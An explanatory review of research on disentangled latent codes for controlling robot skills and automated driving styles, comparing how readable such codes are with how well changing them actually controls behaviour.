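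The robot's left–right symmetry also gives some reason to expect a sensible midpoint. Cathomen and colleagues add a mirror image of every experience to the training data, and for turning, mirroring swaps the two shares. The code (0.5, 0.5) is its own mirror image, so a perfectly symmetric policy should turn neither left nor right on average. In their tests, policies trained with the mirrored data rotated evenly both ways, while those trained without it often favoured one direction. However, they report no measurements of how behaviour changes along a path between two codes, or how much the walking speed changes when the operator adjusts the pitch.

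The training method mattered at least as much as the division into factors. In a navigation task, skills trained with one method for position and another for turning reached the goal 79.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a hand-designed controller. Skills trained with a DUSDi-style method for both factors reached it only 3.9% of the time. Their code had the same two parts, but the position skills covered much less ground.

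Cathomen and colleagues also added a "style" component that rewards a stable standing posture. It reduced unwanted thigh contacts from 4.04% of time steps to 0.03%. Even with the style component, adding the position of a box as a factor led to unsafe behaviour. The component assigned to that factor could change the box's position, but the robot tended to move the box by ramming it, which was too dangerous for a real robot.

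### Giving parts of the code names

*LUCID* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reserves positions in the code for named skills, such as fetching, carrying and releasing. A simulated humanoid uses these skills to move several objects to target locations in order. The reserved part has a 1 in the position for the chosen skill and 0 in the others. The rest contains random numbers, which allow variation within the skill. The program then rescales the whole code to length 1.

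With the structured code, the humanoid placed two objects correctly in 74.2% of attempts on training tasks and 66.4% on new ones. With an unstructured code, it never placed both. Both codes produced distinct behaviours, and a classifier could usually identify the command from the humanoid's movement, with accuracies of 0.86 and 0.95. But the unstructured behaviours were of little use because none of them was a stage of the task. Three of the five structured commands made the humanoid lift the object for a sustained period, while none of the unstructured ones did.

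LUCID's labels identify only whole skills. The random part of the code has no labels, so a user can't tell which number would make the humanoid carry an object higher or walk more slowly. Also, every code in training has a single 1 in its reserved part, so a code halfway between carrying and releasing would be new to the policy. Guo and colleagues didn't test such blends.

*Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) names the subskills, but its system predicts how people drive racing cars or bat in baseball and doesn't control an agent. The system describes a person's behaviour as a mixture of novice and expert examples, with a separate mixing weight for each feature at each moment. It could therefore represent a driver with expert steering and novice braking, which a single novice-to-expert weight couldn't.

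They also warn that labelling part of a code doesn't ensure that changing it will change the behaviour as expected, so they include such changes in training. The program replaces one part of a person's code, such as the part for steering smoothness, with the same part of another person's code and leaves the rest alone. The predicted driving must then show the second person's steering smoothness. For these swaps, the loss measures only the subskill that changed, not whether others, such as braking, stayed the same. It therefore trains controllability more directly than selectivity.

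### When physics links two subskills

Some subskills can't change independently, however well the code separates them. A walking robot's speed equals its step length multiplied by its cadence, so a robot that takes four 20-centimetre steps a second walks at 0.8 metres per second. If its cadence doubles, it speeds up to 1.6 metres per second unless its steps get shorter, and keeping the original speed requires 10-centimetre steps. A user can choose any two of these quantities within the robot's limits, and the third follows from them. In VAE-Loco, the operator sets the velocity and cadence, and the network infers the step length.

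The car has a similar problem. Its headlights are independent of its speed, but its steering is only partly so. A car travelling at speed v around a curve of radius r has a sideways acceleration of v²/r. If the radius is 50 metres, this is 2 metres per second squared at a speed of 10 metres per second. At 20 metres per second it is 8, which is near the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. If the speed doubles while the steering wheel stays at the same angle, the sideways force quadruples, and on a wet road the car may leave the curve. A user who asks for more speed with "the same steering" therefore has to say whether that means the same wheel angle, the same path or the same sideways force.

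This kind of coupling also affects training. Hu and colleagues give the example of a hand moving a computer mouse. The mouse can't move without the hand, so both positions reveal the value of the mouse component. If the penalty in DUSDi were as strong as the reward, the two would cancel and the agent would gain nothing by learning to move the mouse, so λ has to be less than 1. Coupling also slows learning. If two components have five values each and the effect of one depends on the other, the agent may need to try 25 combinations instead of five.

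Sometimes an agent can undo an unavoidable side effect. In one of the grid worlds used by Colaço Carr and colleagues, the agent can't collect a treasure without getting muddy, and it then leaves mud on the clean squares it crosses. The researchers trained skills that collect the treasure and then wash the agent in a puddle. Only agents with these skills could finish the task while leaving mud on fewer than five squares, and they failed to do so when the researchers removed the penalty for side effects.

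Some settings are incompatible, such as standing still and moving forward. Cathomen and colleagues give the policy a weight for each component, so that the operator can choose which one takes priority. The weights improved control in a test with components for turning, tilt, speed and height. In a harder test, each quarter of the terrain had its own component for the robot's position. These commands conflict because the robot can be in only one quarter at a time, and the weights made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the networks calculating the rewards were still learning from periods when a component had almost no weight, when the robot's movements had little to do with that component's command.

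## Does disentanglement guarantee control?

A number in a code can match one subskill perfectly and still give no control over it. Suppose one network takes recordings of a car and writes the car's speed into the first number of a code, and a second network turns the code back into driving. The speed may also be computable from the other numbers, and the second network may have learned to use those instead, in which case changing the first number would not affect the driving.

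Whether a factor can be read from the code is therefore a separate question from whether changing the code changes that factor in the behaviour. Researchers usually answer the first with a probe, a small model that learns to predict the factor from the code. The only way to answer the second is to change the code and measure the behaviour.

### Why the data can't identify the right factors

Many methods try to learn a disentangled code from unlabelled data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

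Suppose speed and steering vary independently across a set of recordings, and each follows a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An obvious code has one number for each. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, which gives two new numbers:

u = (speed + steering) / √2

v = (speed − steering) / √2

A recording with speed 1 and steering 1 has the code (1, 1) on the original axes and (1.41, 0) on the new ones. The new numbers are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A decoder can recover speed and steering from them exactly, so it can rebuild every recording equally well. The KL penalty used by variational autoencoders is also the same for both codes if the standard deviations are all equal. It depends on the sum of the squared means, which is 2 for both codes, and on the standard deviations, which the rotation doesn't change in that case.

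For a user, however, the new code is entangled, because raising u by 1 increases both speed and steering by 0.71.

The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent, continuous factors. There are infinitely many ways to relabel the codes so that every new number depends on every old factor, while the distribution of codes and data stays the same. This holds even for factors spread evenly over a square. Rotating the square directly would change the distribution, but one can convert each factor to a bell curve, rotate, and convert back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that infinite data wouldn't help.

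*DSReg* (2026) demonstrates the problem in control tasks by applying a random rotation to the exact state of a simulated environment. The rotation lost no information, but changing one coordinate of the rotated state moved several factors at once. Without contact labels, VAE-Loco's gait code had a milder version of this fault.

The theorem doesn't rule out success on real data, because real data may have structure that favours the right axes. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that the factors are identifiable if small changes in different factors move the data in perpendicular directions and every combination of factor values is possible. The second assumption helps rule out the rotated axes. If speed and steering can take any combination of values within their ranges, the possible pairs form a square. The rotated axes u and v run along the square's diagonals,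 so when u is at an extreme, v can take only one value.

The second assumption often fails for robots. An object can't hang in mid-air unless a gripper holds it, and two solid objects can't occupy the same place. A walker's speed, step length and cadence can't take every combination of values either.

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. They used six methods and six penalty strengths, with 50 random starting points for each combination. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from chance differences between training runs. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. A developer who finds a dial that controls only speed could therefore lose it by training the same model again.

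### Music models with good codes and poor control

With labels, a developer can choose what an axis represents, for example by reserving one number for speed and training the encoder to put speed there. In *Is Disentanglement Enough?*, Pati and Lerch (2021) tested whether this is enough to control music generation. They used short artificial melodies with nine known properties: the home note, the octave, the scale, the rhythm of each of the two bars, and whether the notes in each of the four chords rise or fall. A program can check all nine in any melody a model produces.

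They compared three ways of using the labels. I-VAE attaches a classifier to each reserved number. S2-VAE pushes the number to match the property's value. AR-VAE applies a penalty calculated across each batch of melodies. All three rebuilt melodies with over 90% accuracy and scored similarly on three standard measures of disentanglement.

Pati and Lerch then took 1,024 melodies, moved one reserved number at a time through six settings, and counted which properties changed. They also drew 10,000 codes at random and recorded how often the resulting melodies had valid properties, meaning ones that occur in the training data.

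| Method | Effect of moving a reserved number | Valid properties at random codes |
|---|---|---|
| I-VAE | Mostly changes its own property, but in an unpredictable order | 44.8% |
| S2-VAE | Changes rhythm gradually, but scale is hard to control | 54.4% |
| AR-VAE | Changes other properties more often, and may leave the scale unchanged | 24.4% |

In one plot for I-VAE, moving the rhythm number across its range produced only 5 of the 28 possible rhythms, and their order didn't match the order in the encoder's codes. The encoder had put the rhythms in separate places, but the decoder hadn't learned to produce the right rhythm at each place.

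Pati and Lerch attribute the results to a difference between the encoder and the decoder. The encoder learns from labels to sort melodies, and the disentanglement measures score this sorting. The decoder learns mainly from codes that belong to real melodies, and its output is unpredictable in other regions, which they call holes. White's "dead zones" in image generators are the same problem.

Adjusting a single number can move a code into a hole, a region without training data. Suppose the training data contains slow cars that turn sharply, with codes near (0, 0), and fast cars that go straight, with codes near (1, 1). Changing only the first number of a slow car's code gives (1, 0), which is far from both groups. *FlexCausal* (2026) warns that fixing one part of a code at a chosen value can have this effect in image models. It suggests averaging the codes of the examples with the highest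 values of a factor, doing the same for the lowest, and moving along the direction from one average to the other. This keeps the code closer to the data. If each factor has several numbers of its own, the direction can follow the way those numbers normally vary together.

### How far this applies to agents

The percentages in the music study don't carry over to robots. A melody can't be halfway between two scales, so some of the holes were probably unavoidable. Two of the methods also had to put the scales in an arbitrary order (major at 0, harmonic minor at ½ and blues at 1), whereas speed has a natural order and a meaningful midpoint.

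The imbalance between encoder and decoder carries over to some agents. PADL and the Parameterized Diffusion Policy learn from codes that an encoder assigned to recordings, so their policies have little or no practice with other codes. The imbalance matters less for DUSDi, which draws each code at random during training and rewards the policy for the code's effects. If a randomly drawn code predicts the car's speed, it must have influenced the speed, because nothing else connects the two.

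Holes in the latent space may be harder to notice in an agent than in a music generator. A program can flag a melody that fits no known scale, but a policy outputs plausible-looking joint movements for any latent code, and the fault may appear only after the robot has started to move.

Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) provide evidence closer to driving in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*. Their model generates the movements of nearby vehicles, such as one cutting into the lane, to test automated cars. It doesn't drive a car itself. They trained it on about 44,600 real manoeuvres from German highways, and each code has ten numbers.

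They first measured how readable the codes were. A probe limited to a weighted sum of the ten numbers explained 94% of the variation in vehicles' starting speed (R² = 0.94). They then changed one number at a time, starting from the average code. The main speed number was fairly selective. Increasing it by 0.2 changed the starting and final speeds by 0.16 standard deviations each, and everything else they measured by at most 0.03.

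The size of the response was less predictable. Even a fourth-degree curve explained only 76% of the variation in how starting speed responded, and 65% for final position in the lane. Someone setting the dial couldn't rely on a straight line, even though speed was almost a straight-line function of the code, or on a single curve, because its shape depended on the manoeuvre.

Some properties could be read from the numbers but not adjusted by changing any one of them. A small neural network could predict the length of a manoeuvre's final phase with an R² of 0.66, but no reported change of 0.2 to a single number shifted that length by as much as a tenth of a standard deviation. Changing several numbers together might have worked.

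Realistic-looking output didn't guarantee that a vehicle could follow it, either. Among manoeuvres that crossed several lanes to the left, 74.5% of the generated ones met all the physical limits that Mammen and colleagues checked, compared with 84.3% of the real ones. The training data had few examples of this manoeuvre.

### Commanding a robot arm with weak labels

In *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) measured both readability and control in a simulated robot arm that learns from camera images to push objects, pick them up or open a door. The labels are answers to simple comparisons between two images, such as which one shows the door open wider. An encoder e learns from these labels to give each named factor its own number.

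The agent then practises reaching goals in the encoder's code. A user chooses which factors matter, and the program draws a target value z for each, evenly between the lowest and highest values in the data. The reward is

r = −‖e(s′) − z‖²

where s′ is the state after each action and e(s′) contains only the chosen factors. If the target is (0.5, 0.2) and the object's position has the code (0.4, 0.2), the reward is −0.01.

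This avoids two problems with earlier skill spaces. The agent trains on intermediate values, and its reward depends on reaching the value it received, so swapping two codes would reduce the reward.

The table compares readability with control. Readability is the correlation between an object's true position in an image and the matching number in the code. Control is the correlation between the number the agent received as its goal and the object's position at the end of the attempt.

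| Objects on the table | Coordinate of the target object | Readability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | x | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| One | y | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Three | x | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Three | y | 0.92 | 0.89 |

With one object, control was almost as good as readability. With three, the code still gave the target's x-coordinate accurately, but the arm was clearly worse at putting the object where the code specified. Even with a good code, the agent still has to be able to push the right object through a cluttered scene.

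Correlation is also a lenient measure, because an arm that always moved the object half the requested distance would score a perfect 1. These figures also don't measure side effects, such as whether the arm disturbed the other two objects.

Another comparison suggests that making factors readable isn't enough. Lee and colleagues trained a rival system to predict the exact factor values from its code. This required more detailed labels than their own method, but the rival still learned the tasks less well. Their method needed relatively few labels; according to the appendix of *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, 1,024 comparisons were generally enough for good performance, and factors irrelevant to the task, such as lighting, needed none. But a user has to know which factors are relevant. Leaving one out can slow learning, and adding a spurious one can blind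 the agent to part of its surroundings.

### Swapping subskills between racing drivers

SAIL, a driver-prediction system by Schrum and colleagues, gives each person one code for all their laps, with separate parts for six subskills: vehicle handling, gaze, know-how, control inputs, physical ability and perception. During training, it also swaps subskills between people's codes. The racing data came from 95 people, from novices to experts, who drove 1,545 laps in a simulator.

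SAIL mixes expert and novice driving with the formula

prediction = α × expert + (1 − α) × novice

where α is the mixing weight, between 0 and 1. If the expert enters a corner at 40 metres per second, the novice at 30, and α is 0.7, the predicted speed is 37. The expert pattern comes from the best driver. The novice pattern is a weighted mix of several common ways in which novices drive, and the code sets the weights.

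No recording exists of a driver with a swapped subskill, so the program can't compare the prediction for such a driver with real driving. Instead, a second network estimates the subskill from the predicted driving, and its estimate must match the measured score of the person who supplied the subskill.

Schrum and colleagues measured readability with an alignment ratio, which is higher when each part of the code predicts its own subskill better than the others. They measured control with a targeted change index, which is higher when a swap mainly changes the intended features of the predicted driving. The racing results are below, with standard errors in brackets.

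| Method | Alignment ratio | Targeted change |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.25 (0.79) | 0.93 (0.06) |
| SAIL without swaps | 1.24 (0.08) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| SAIL without swaps or novice–expert blending | 1.11 (0.21) | 0.73 (0.05) |
| Autoencoder trained with subskill scores | 2.40 (0.17) | 0.63 (0.03) |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.05 (0.14) | 0.78 (0.06) |
| β-VAE | 1.12 (0.11) | 0.63 (0.03) |

Making the subskills easier to read didn't make them easier to change separately. The autoencoder with subskill scores had about twice the alignment ratio of the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a strong KL penalty, but exactly the same targeted change. It did worse on targeted change than the plain autoencoder, which had no labels.

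SAIL did best on both measures, but the swaps may not be why its changes were so well targeted. Removing them lowered targeted change only from 0.93 to 0.89, well within the reported errors, although Schrum and colleagues say the removal substantially reduced all their interpretability scores. Alignment fell much more, from 3.25 to 1.24. Removing the novice–expert blending as well lowered targeted change to 0.73, so the blending may matter more for control.

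The baseball results are weaker. They come from 13 players and 74 recorded swings, which Schrum and colleagues supplemented with artificial ones. SAIL scored 0.146 on targeted change, compared with 0.144 for the autoencoder with subskill scores and 0.140 for the β-VAE, with errors of about 0.02. Their alignment ratios were 0.758, 0.724 and 0.046, respectively, so the β-VAE was much less readable than the other two methods but gave practically the same control.

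A professional coach's ratings of 22 other drivers also agreed well with SAIL's overall estimates of their skill (rank correlation 0.81). This supports using the code to assess people, but it doesn't show that changing the code would make a car drive differently, because SAIL only predicts trajectories. Its formula blends each feature separately, so it doesn't ensure that the predicted speed matches the predicted positions, or that either suits the car's tyres.

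### Training on interpolated codes

Image researchers have tried training directly on the changes that a user might make. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2021) propose a method called controllable interpolation regularisation in *Encouraging Disentangled and Convex Representation with Controllable Interpolation Regularization*. During training, the program interpolates only the part of the code for one attribute, such as glasses on a face. The decoder makes an image from the new code, and the encoder turns that image back into a code. The penalty is

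‖other parts before − other parts after‖

where the bars stand for the total absolute difference. If the other parts were (0.2, 0.5) and come back as (0.3, 0.5), the penalty is 0.1.

Ge and colleagues added this to three existing image systems and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each interpolated image was high quality. The average rose from 12% to 60% in one system, from 18% to 33% in another, and from 13% to 40% in the third. These gains suggest that training can fill some of the holes.

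But the penalty can only detect changes in things that the encoder encodes. If an encoder for driving didn't encode the headlights, a speed dial could switch them off without any penalty. The penalty would also be zero if changing the code had no effect, so other parts of the training have to make sure that the chosen attribute changes. For an agent, a safer version would run the policy and measure the results with sensors, though this would take far longer than decoding an image.

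*Controlla* (Murthy, Karimi Monsefi and Ramnath, 2026) edits the emotion in a picture of a face while holding a separate code for the person's identity fixed. It moves the emotion code along a graph that links similar emotions rather than in a straight line, so a change can pass through related expressions. In the paper's examples, this gave smoother transitions and preserved identity better than linear interpolation.

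Murthy and colleagues also replaced the graph with a random one. The disentanglement score fell from 0.69 to 0.56, while the accuracy of the final emotion fell only from 76.4% to 73.7%. The meaningful graph evidently helped, but the two scores again changed by very different amounts. Neither of these image methods has to keep a body balanced along the way.

### What a test of control should change and measure

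A disentanglement test may not test control even if it uses interventions. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) describes the interventional robustness score, which holds one factor of the data fixed, changes the others, and checks whether the code for the fixed factor stays the same. This test intervenes on the data and measures the encoder, so the score would be the same even if the code had no effect on the decoder or policy.

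Another approach is to erase a property from a model's internal code and measure the effect on its behaviour. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises work by Elazar and colleagues, who did this with a language model. Because almost any damage can affect performance, they also removed the same amount of information at random as a comparison. They found that how well a probe could read a property didn't correlate with how important the property was to the task.

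| Test | What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Nothing | Whether the code predicts the factor |
| Interventional robustness | Other factors in the data | Whether the factor's code stays the same |
| Removal | Information in the code | Whether behaviour changes |
| Setting the dial | One part of the code | Whether behaviour changes as intended, and what else changes |

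Removing a network's information about speed can show whether the network uses it. Testing whether adding 1 to a number makes a car go 5 metres per second faster requires changing that number and measuring the car's speed.

The result needs comparisons too. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) studies networks that predict how an environment will develop. It requires a single edit to the network's internal state to produce the intended trajectory over the following steps, and the result to differ from those of no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. For a robot, the random edit should be as large as the real one, because otherwise a dial could appear to work when any large disturbance would make the robot speed up.

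A tester can compare side effects measured in different units by dividing each change by the usual spread of that quantity, as Mammen and colleagues do. Suppose turning up a car's speed dial adds 4 metres per second, where the standard deviation is 5, and shifts the car 0.1 metres sideways, where the standard deviation is 0.5. The changes are 0.8 and 0.2 standard deviations, so 80% of the total change is in speed. But a dial that produced changes of 0.008 and 0.002 would also score 80%, although it would barely affect the car. The tester therefore has to report both the size of the intended change and its share of the total.

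The measurements should come from the executed behaviour, not the encoder, and should include everything that ought to stay fixed. They must be taken at intermediate settings as well as at the endpoints, and in different situations. If changing the speed setting doesn't affect a car's path on a straight road, that is little evidence that it won't affect the path on a bend.

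## Can people use such a space to set how an automated car drives?

Passengers already have words for driving style, which makes it a good case for measuring what a control does. Somebody who asks a car to drive less aggressively probably expects it to slow down, change lanes less often and leave more room ahead. A direction in a latent space can be called "aggressiveness" but change only some of these behaviours.

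### Finding a direction for aggressiveness

Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2024), in *MAVERIC*, built such a dial for highway driving in a simulator:

1. People drive the simulated car. The system learns a code of three numbers for each driver, together with networks that turn a code into driving decisions.
2. Each driver also fills in a questionnaire about aggressive driving, and another network learns to predict the score from the three numbers.
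3. When a new person drives, the networks stay fixed and the system only finds a code for that person.
4. To make the car more aggressive than this person, the system moves the code in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest.

The direction in step 4 is the gradient of the prediction. Suppose that, near one driver's code, the predicted score rises by 6 points for each unit increase in the first number, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. The gradient is (6, 2, 3), which has length 7, so moving the code one unit in that direction raises the predicted score by 7 points. Raising it by 15 points takes a move of about 2.1 units. Moving the code by (1, −3, 0) leaves the predicted score unchanged, because 6 × 1 − 2 × 3 = 0.

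The questionnaire comes from *The Aggressive Driving Behavior Scale* (Houston, Harris and Norman, 2003). It has 11 items, such as driving 20 mph over the limit and honking at other drivers, and people rate how often they have done each one. In MAVERIC the total ran from 11 to 55. The "aggressive" car added 15 points to a person's predicted score and the "cautious" car subtracted 15, a shift of about a third of the range. The system kept scores within the scale, so for a driver with a score of 20 the cautious car could only go down by 9.

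### What changed along the axis

Thirty people drove in the first study, which supplied the training data. In the second, another 24 drove the highway themselves and then rode in four versions of the automated car: one that mimicked their driving, the aggressive and cautious versions, and one with its code shifted in a direction that left the predicted score unchanged.

The researchers first checked how participants' own driving varied with the position of their codes along the aggressiveness axis:

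| Measure | Correlation with position on the axis |
|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.49 |
| Number of lane changes | 0.47 |
| Time gap to the car ahead at a lane change | −0.46 |
| Distance to the car behind when merging back | −0.43 |
| Minimum distance to the car ahead | not significant |
| Share of time in the left lane | not significant |
| Driver's rating of their own aggressiveness | 0.92 |

The axis matched people's self-reports much better than it matched any single behaviour. A correlation of 0.92 accounts for about 85% of the variation, and one of 0.49 for about 24%. On a road with a 55 mph limit, participants' average speeds ranged from 54.5 mph at the least aggressive end of the axis to 78.56 mph at the other.

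The aggressive version drove faster than the mimic, changed lanes more often and left less room when merging back, even though it met the same number of slower cars. The cautious version did the opposite. Passengers rated the aggressive car as significantly more aggressive than the mimic and the cautious car as significantly less. Changing the code and measuring the driving therefore gave good evidence that the dial changes the driving in the intended direction. But each passenger experienced only three points on the axis, so a user still couldn't look up how many miles per hour slower a five-point change would make the car.

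### The distance to the car ahead

Surprisingly, the minimum distance to the car ahead didn't vary significantly along the axis. Two of the 11 questionnaire items are about following another car closely, so one would expect a lower score to mean a longer gap.

Schrum and colleagues suggest that participants never had to follow a slow car because they could always change lanes to pass it. That is plausible, but it applies only to roads where overtaking is easy. Aggressive drivers may well follow more closely in heavy traffic or on a single-lane road, and the data include no driving in those conditions. The study also had only about two dozen participants, so a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.4 to be significant, and a moderate link could have gone undetected.

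Following distance did change when the researchers moved the code sideways, around an ellipse on which the predicted aggression score stayed constant. Its correlation with position around the ellipse was 0.68, though the exact figure depends partly on the starting point, which is arbitrary. The share of time in the left lane also varied. So the three-number code contains a setting related to following distance, but it lies in an unnamed direction, and a person can't reach it with the aggressiveness dial alone. Passengers rated the sideways versions as about as aggressive as their own driving, so a survey about aggressiveness wouldn't have revealed the change.

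Selecting "less aggressive" slows the car but does not necessarily increase its minimum headway, so a passenger who wanted it to hang back may find it just as close to the car ahead as before. The lower speed does give the car some extra time to react. A 30-metre gap lasts 0.85 seconds at 78.56 mph and 1.2 seconds at 54.5 mph.

Schrum and colleagues write that their method can "isolate and modulate" aggressiveness. Their results support "modulate" well, but whether the method isolates aggressiveness depends on what counts as aggressiveness, because speed, lane changes and merging gaps all changed together. Someone who wants fewer lane changes at the same speed needs a more targeted control, in the sense measured for SAIL.

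### Why the network doesn't operate the pedals

MAVERIC's learned model doesn't output throttle and steering. It sets targets for conventional controllers, which work out the actual commands within safety constraints.

This matters because a shifted code may be unlike that of any driver in the training data, and 30 drivers leave large gaps even in a space of three numbers. If a network operated the pedals directly, a strange output for an unfamiliar code would directly control the car. A strange target speed is easier to recognise and limit, and the controllers can apply the same constraints whatever style the passenger has chosen. ANYmal's low-level controller similarly kept joint torques within limits when the gait code went outside its training range. This arrangement helps the car keep driving competently, but it doesn't ensure that the dial does what its name says, so a car can satisfy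 every constraint and still follow more closely than its passenger wanted.

### Which styles people preferred

Many participants did not want a car that drives as they do, contrary to what designers might assume. More than 20% preferred the aggressive car to the one that mimicked their own driving, and more than 25% preferred the cautious car to the mimic. Fifteen of the 24 participants rated the cautious car at least as competent as the mimic, and nine found the aggressive car more comfortable than the mimic.

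Conscientious participants tended to favour the cautious car, and people who described themselves as fast drivers tended to favour the aggressive one. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and make no causal claim, which is sensible because they compared many traits and ratings in only 24 people. Still, the split in preferences is a good reason to let people adjust how the car drives, since a car that copied each person's own driving would have disappointed many of them.

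### Training a number to mean aggressiveness

MAVERIC learns a code and then looks for aggressiveness in it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *STAGE*, instead reserve one number, the style value, and train it to rise with aggressiveness. Their network compares pairs of recorded moments. If it gives them style values V₁ and V₂, the probability that the first is more aggressive is

P = e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂)

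With V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 0, this is 0.73. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so it is 0.31 if the first moment is more aggressive and 1.31 if the second is.

The correct answers come from a scoring formula, because asking people to compare thousands of pairs would cost too much. The score increases with speed and throttle. If another vehicle is within 20 metres, the score also increases with closeness to it and deviation from the lane line. The style value therefore includes proximity by design, whereas MAVERIC's axis reflected only what happened to vary with people's questionnaire answers.

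The rest of the network learns to imitate the recorded driving, given the scene, the style value and a second code for variation unrelated to style. During use, the second code is set to zero and the passenger sets the style value with a slider from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). Unlike MAVERIC, STAGE outputs steering, throttle and brake commands directly.

Liu and colleagues collected the data with a steering wheel and pedals connected to a simulator, and asked drivers to vary their style deliberately. They illustrate the slider in three scenes. In a left turn across traffic, higher values gave faster planned paths. On a straight road, the car waited behind others at low values and overtook them at high ones. In a right turn, changing the style value sometimes changed the lane the car turned into, which few passengers would expect from an aggressiveness slider.

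They also measured how much of the route each method completed safely, averaged over 20 random scenarios:

| Method | Route completed safely | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 51.0% | 22.8 |
| Imitation with the style value | 62.1% | 25.1 |
| Imitation with the second code only | 83.4% | 15.4 |
| Second code plus three fixed styles | 78.6% | 28.6 |
| STAGE (style value and second code) | 92.1% | 20.1 |

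The second code mattered most, adding 30 points to the version that had only the style value. STAGE's 8.7-point lead over the version without any style control is less certain, because it is about one and a half times its standard error if the scenarios were independent. A standard deviation of 20 around a mean of 92 suggests that most runs finished and a few ended badly.

These averages don't show how safe the car is at each position of the slider, which is important to a passenger. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the results to human drivers who adjust the style during a run, and they report no separate collision rates. On comfort, they report that STAGE braked less often and used lighter throttle than most of the alternatives. This is a reasonable proxy, but they didn't ask passengers.

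The test of STAGE's style value is partly circular because STAGE's own style network scored the results. The researchers calculated style values for a human drive and gave them to STAGE. The scores for STAGE's driving followed the human's more closely than those for a method with three fixed styles did. This shows that STAGE is consistent with its own scale, but a person might still disagree with that scale.

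Liu and colleagues acknowledge one such disagreement. The same style value could produce full acceleration from a standing start in one scene and a slow turn at an intersection in another, so a driver might have to keep readjusting the slider. The scoring formula probably contributes to this, since it ignores the type of road when it uses speed. Taking a sharp corner at 40 km/h may frighten a passenger more than driving at 90 km/h on an empty highway, but the highway driving has the higher speed score.

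### What the labels can establish

A questionnaire total can hide large differences between drivers. Houston and colleagues found that their items fell into two groups, seven about conflict with other drivers and four about speeding, with a correlation of 0.54 between them. On a five-point version, someone who answers 5 to every speeding item and 1 to everything else scores 27. Someone who never speeds but often honks and makes rude gestures can get the same total. Honking and rude gestures are of little use in an automated car, but a network trained on totals is trained to give both drivers the same score.

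Houston and colleagues validated their scale on 200 students by comparing it with other questionnaires, such as those on hostility and competitiveness, rather than with measured driving. However, *Psychometric examination and validation of the aggressive driving scale (ADS)* found that scores on a different self-report questionnaire predicted speeding, running red lights and collisions in a simulator.

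But even an accurate prediction describes differences between people. If the aggressive drivers in a sample also happened to brake late, the learned direction would probably include late braking, even if nobody considered it aggressive. As with a probe, the way to check is to shift the code along that direction and measure how the car's driving changes.

Comparisons between pairs are also limited because they establish an order but not a scale. Adding 5 to every style value leaves all of STAGE's probabilities the same, and stretching the scale keeps every pair in the same order. A setting of 0.5 therefore may not feel half as aggressive to a passenger as a setting of 1.

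People can judge whether the name of a driving style matches their impression of it. In *Drive My Way* (2026), evaluators watched clips of the same scene driven under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions and judged whether each clip fitted its instruction. The two systems designed to follow style instructions did better than one that wasn't. Such ratings are the right way to test whether a name fits, but MAVERIC's sideways versions show that following distance can change while ratings of aggressiveness stay much the same.

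### Setting the quantity itself

Commercial cars already have controls with names like these. Tesla's manual page for its driver-assistance system, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. The descriptions cover speed and lane changes, which also varied most clearly along MAVERIC's axis, but they don't give a following distance for any profile.

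In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), editor Fred Lambert describes using the Standard profile on a road with a 50 km/h limit. The car reached 78 km/h, and a police officer stopped it. Earlier software let drivers choose how far above the limit the car could go, and Lambert would have set this to 15 km/h, for a maximum of 65. This is one driver's account of one road, but it illustrates how a named style can leave out a specific preference, such as a maximum speed. In August 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, called a maximum-speed control an "anti pattern" and said the company was working on learning drivers' implied preferences, according to the news site Teslarati. Drivers' actions are ambiguous labels too, because a driver who brakes may object to the speed, the gap ahead or something at the roadside.

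*PEDRA*, by Tian and Shi, learns from a person's driving how many metres of room to keep in front, behind, on the left and on the right. Its controller uses these four distances instead of style names. An engineer can read and override them, which isn't possible with three unlabelled numbers.

However, a margin set in metres mainly determines when the car starts to react, and doesn't guarantee that distance. The system gradually blends in a safer command as other vehicles intrude on the margin. Tian and Shi's measure of how well margins match a driver's habits also doesn't account for their overall size. If a driver keeps 20 metres in front and 2 metres at each side, margins of 10 metres and 1 metre get a perfect score as long as the rear margin is halved too.

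A simulated car drove 44 routes where the unmodified planner had repeatedly crashed, using profiles from three drivers with different tolerance for risk. The collision rate was 53.0% with the most cautious driver's profile and 85.3% with the least cautious driver's. The system had a minimum front margin based on a standard formula for safe distances, but with the riskier of these two profiles the car broke the formula's limits in about 30% of frames.

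## Can behaviours be blended inside a model that has no skill code?

Most of the controllers described so far have an input designed for setting behaviour, such as a latent code, a style value or a list of distances. Many neural networks have no such input, but they compute thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, to produce their output. Changing these activations while the network runs, which is called activation steering, can change what the network does.

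### Adding the difference between two averages

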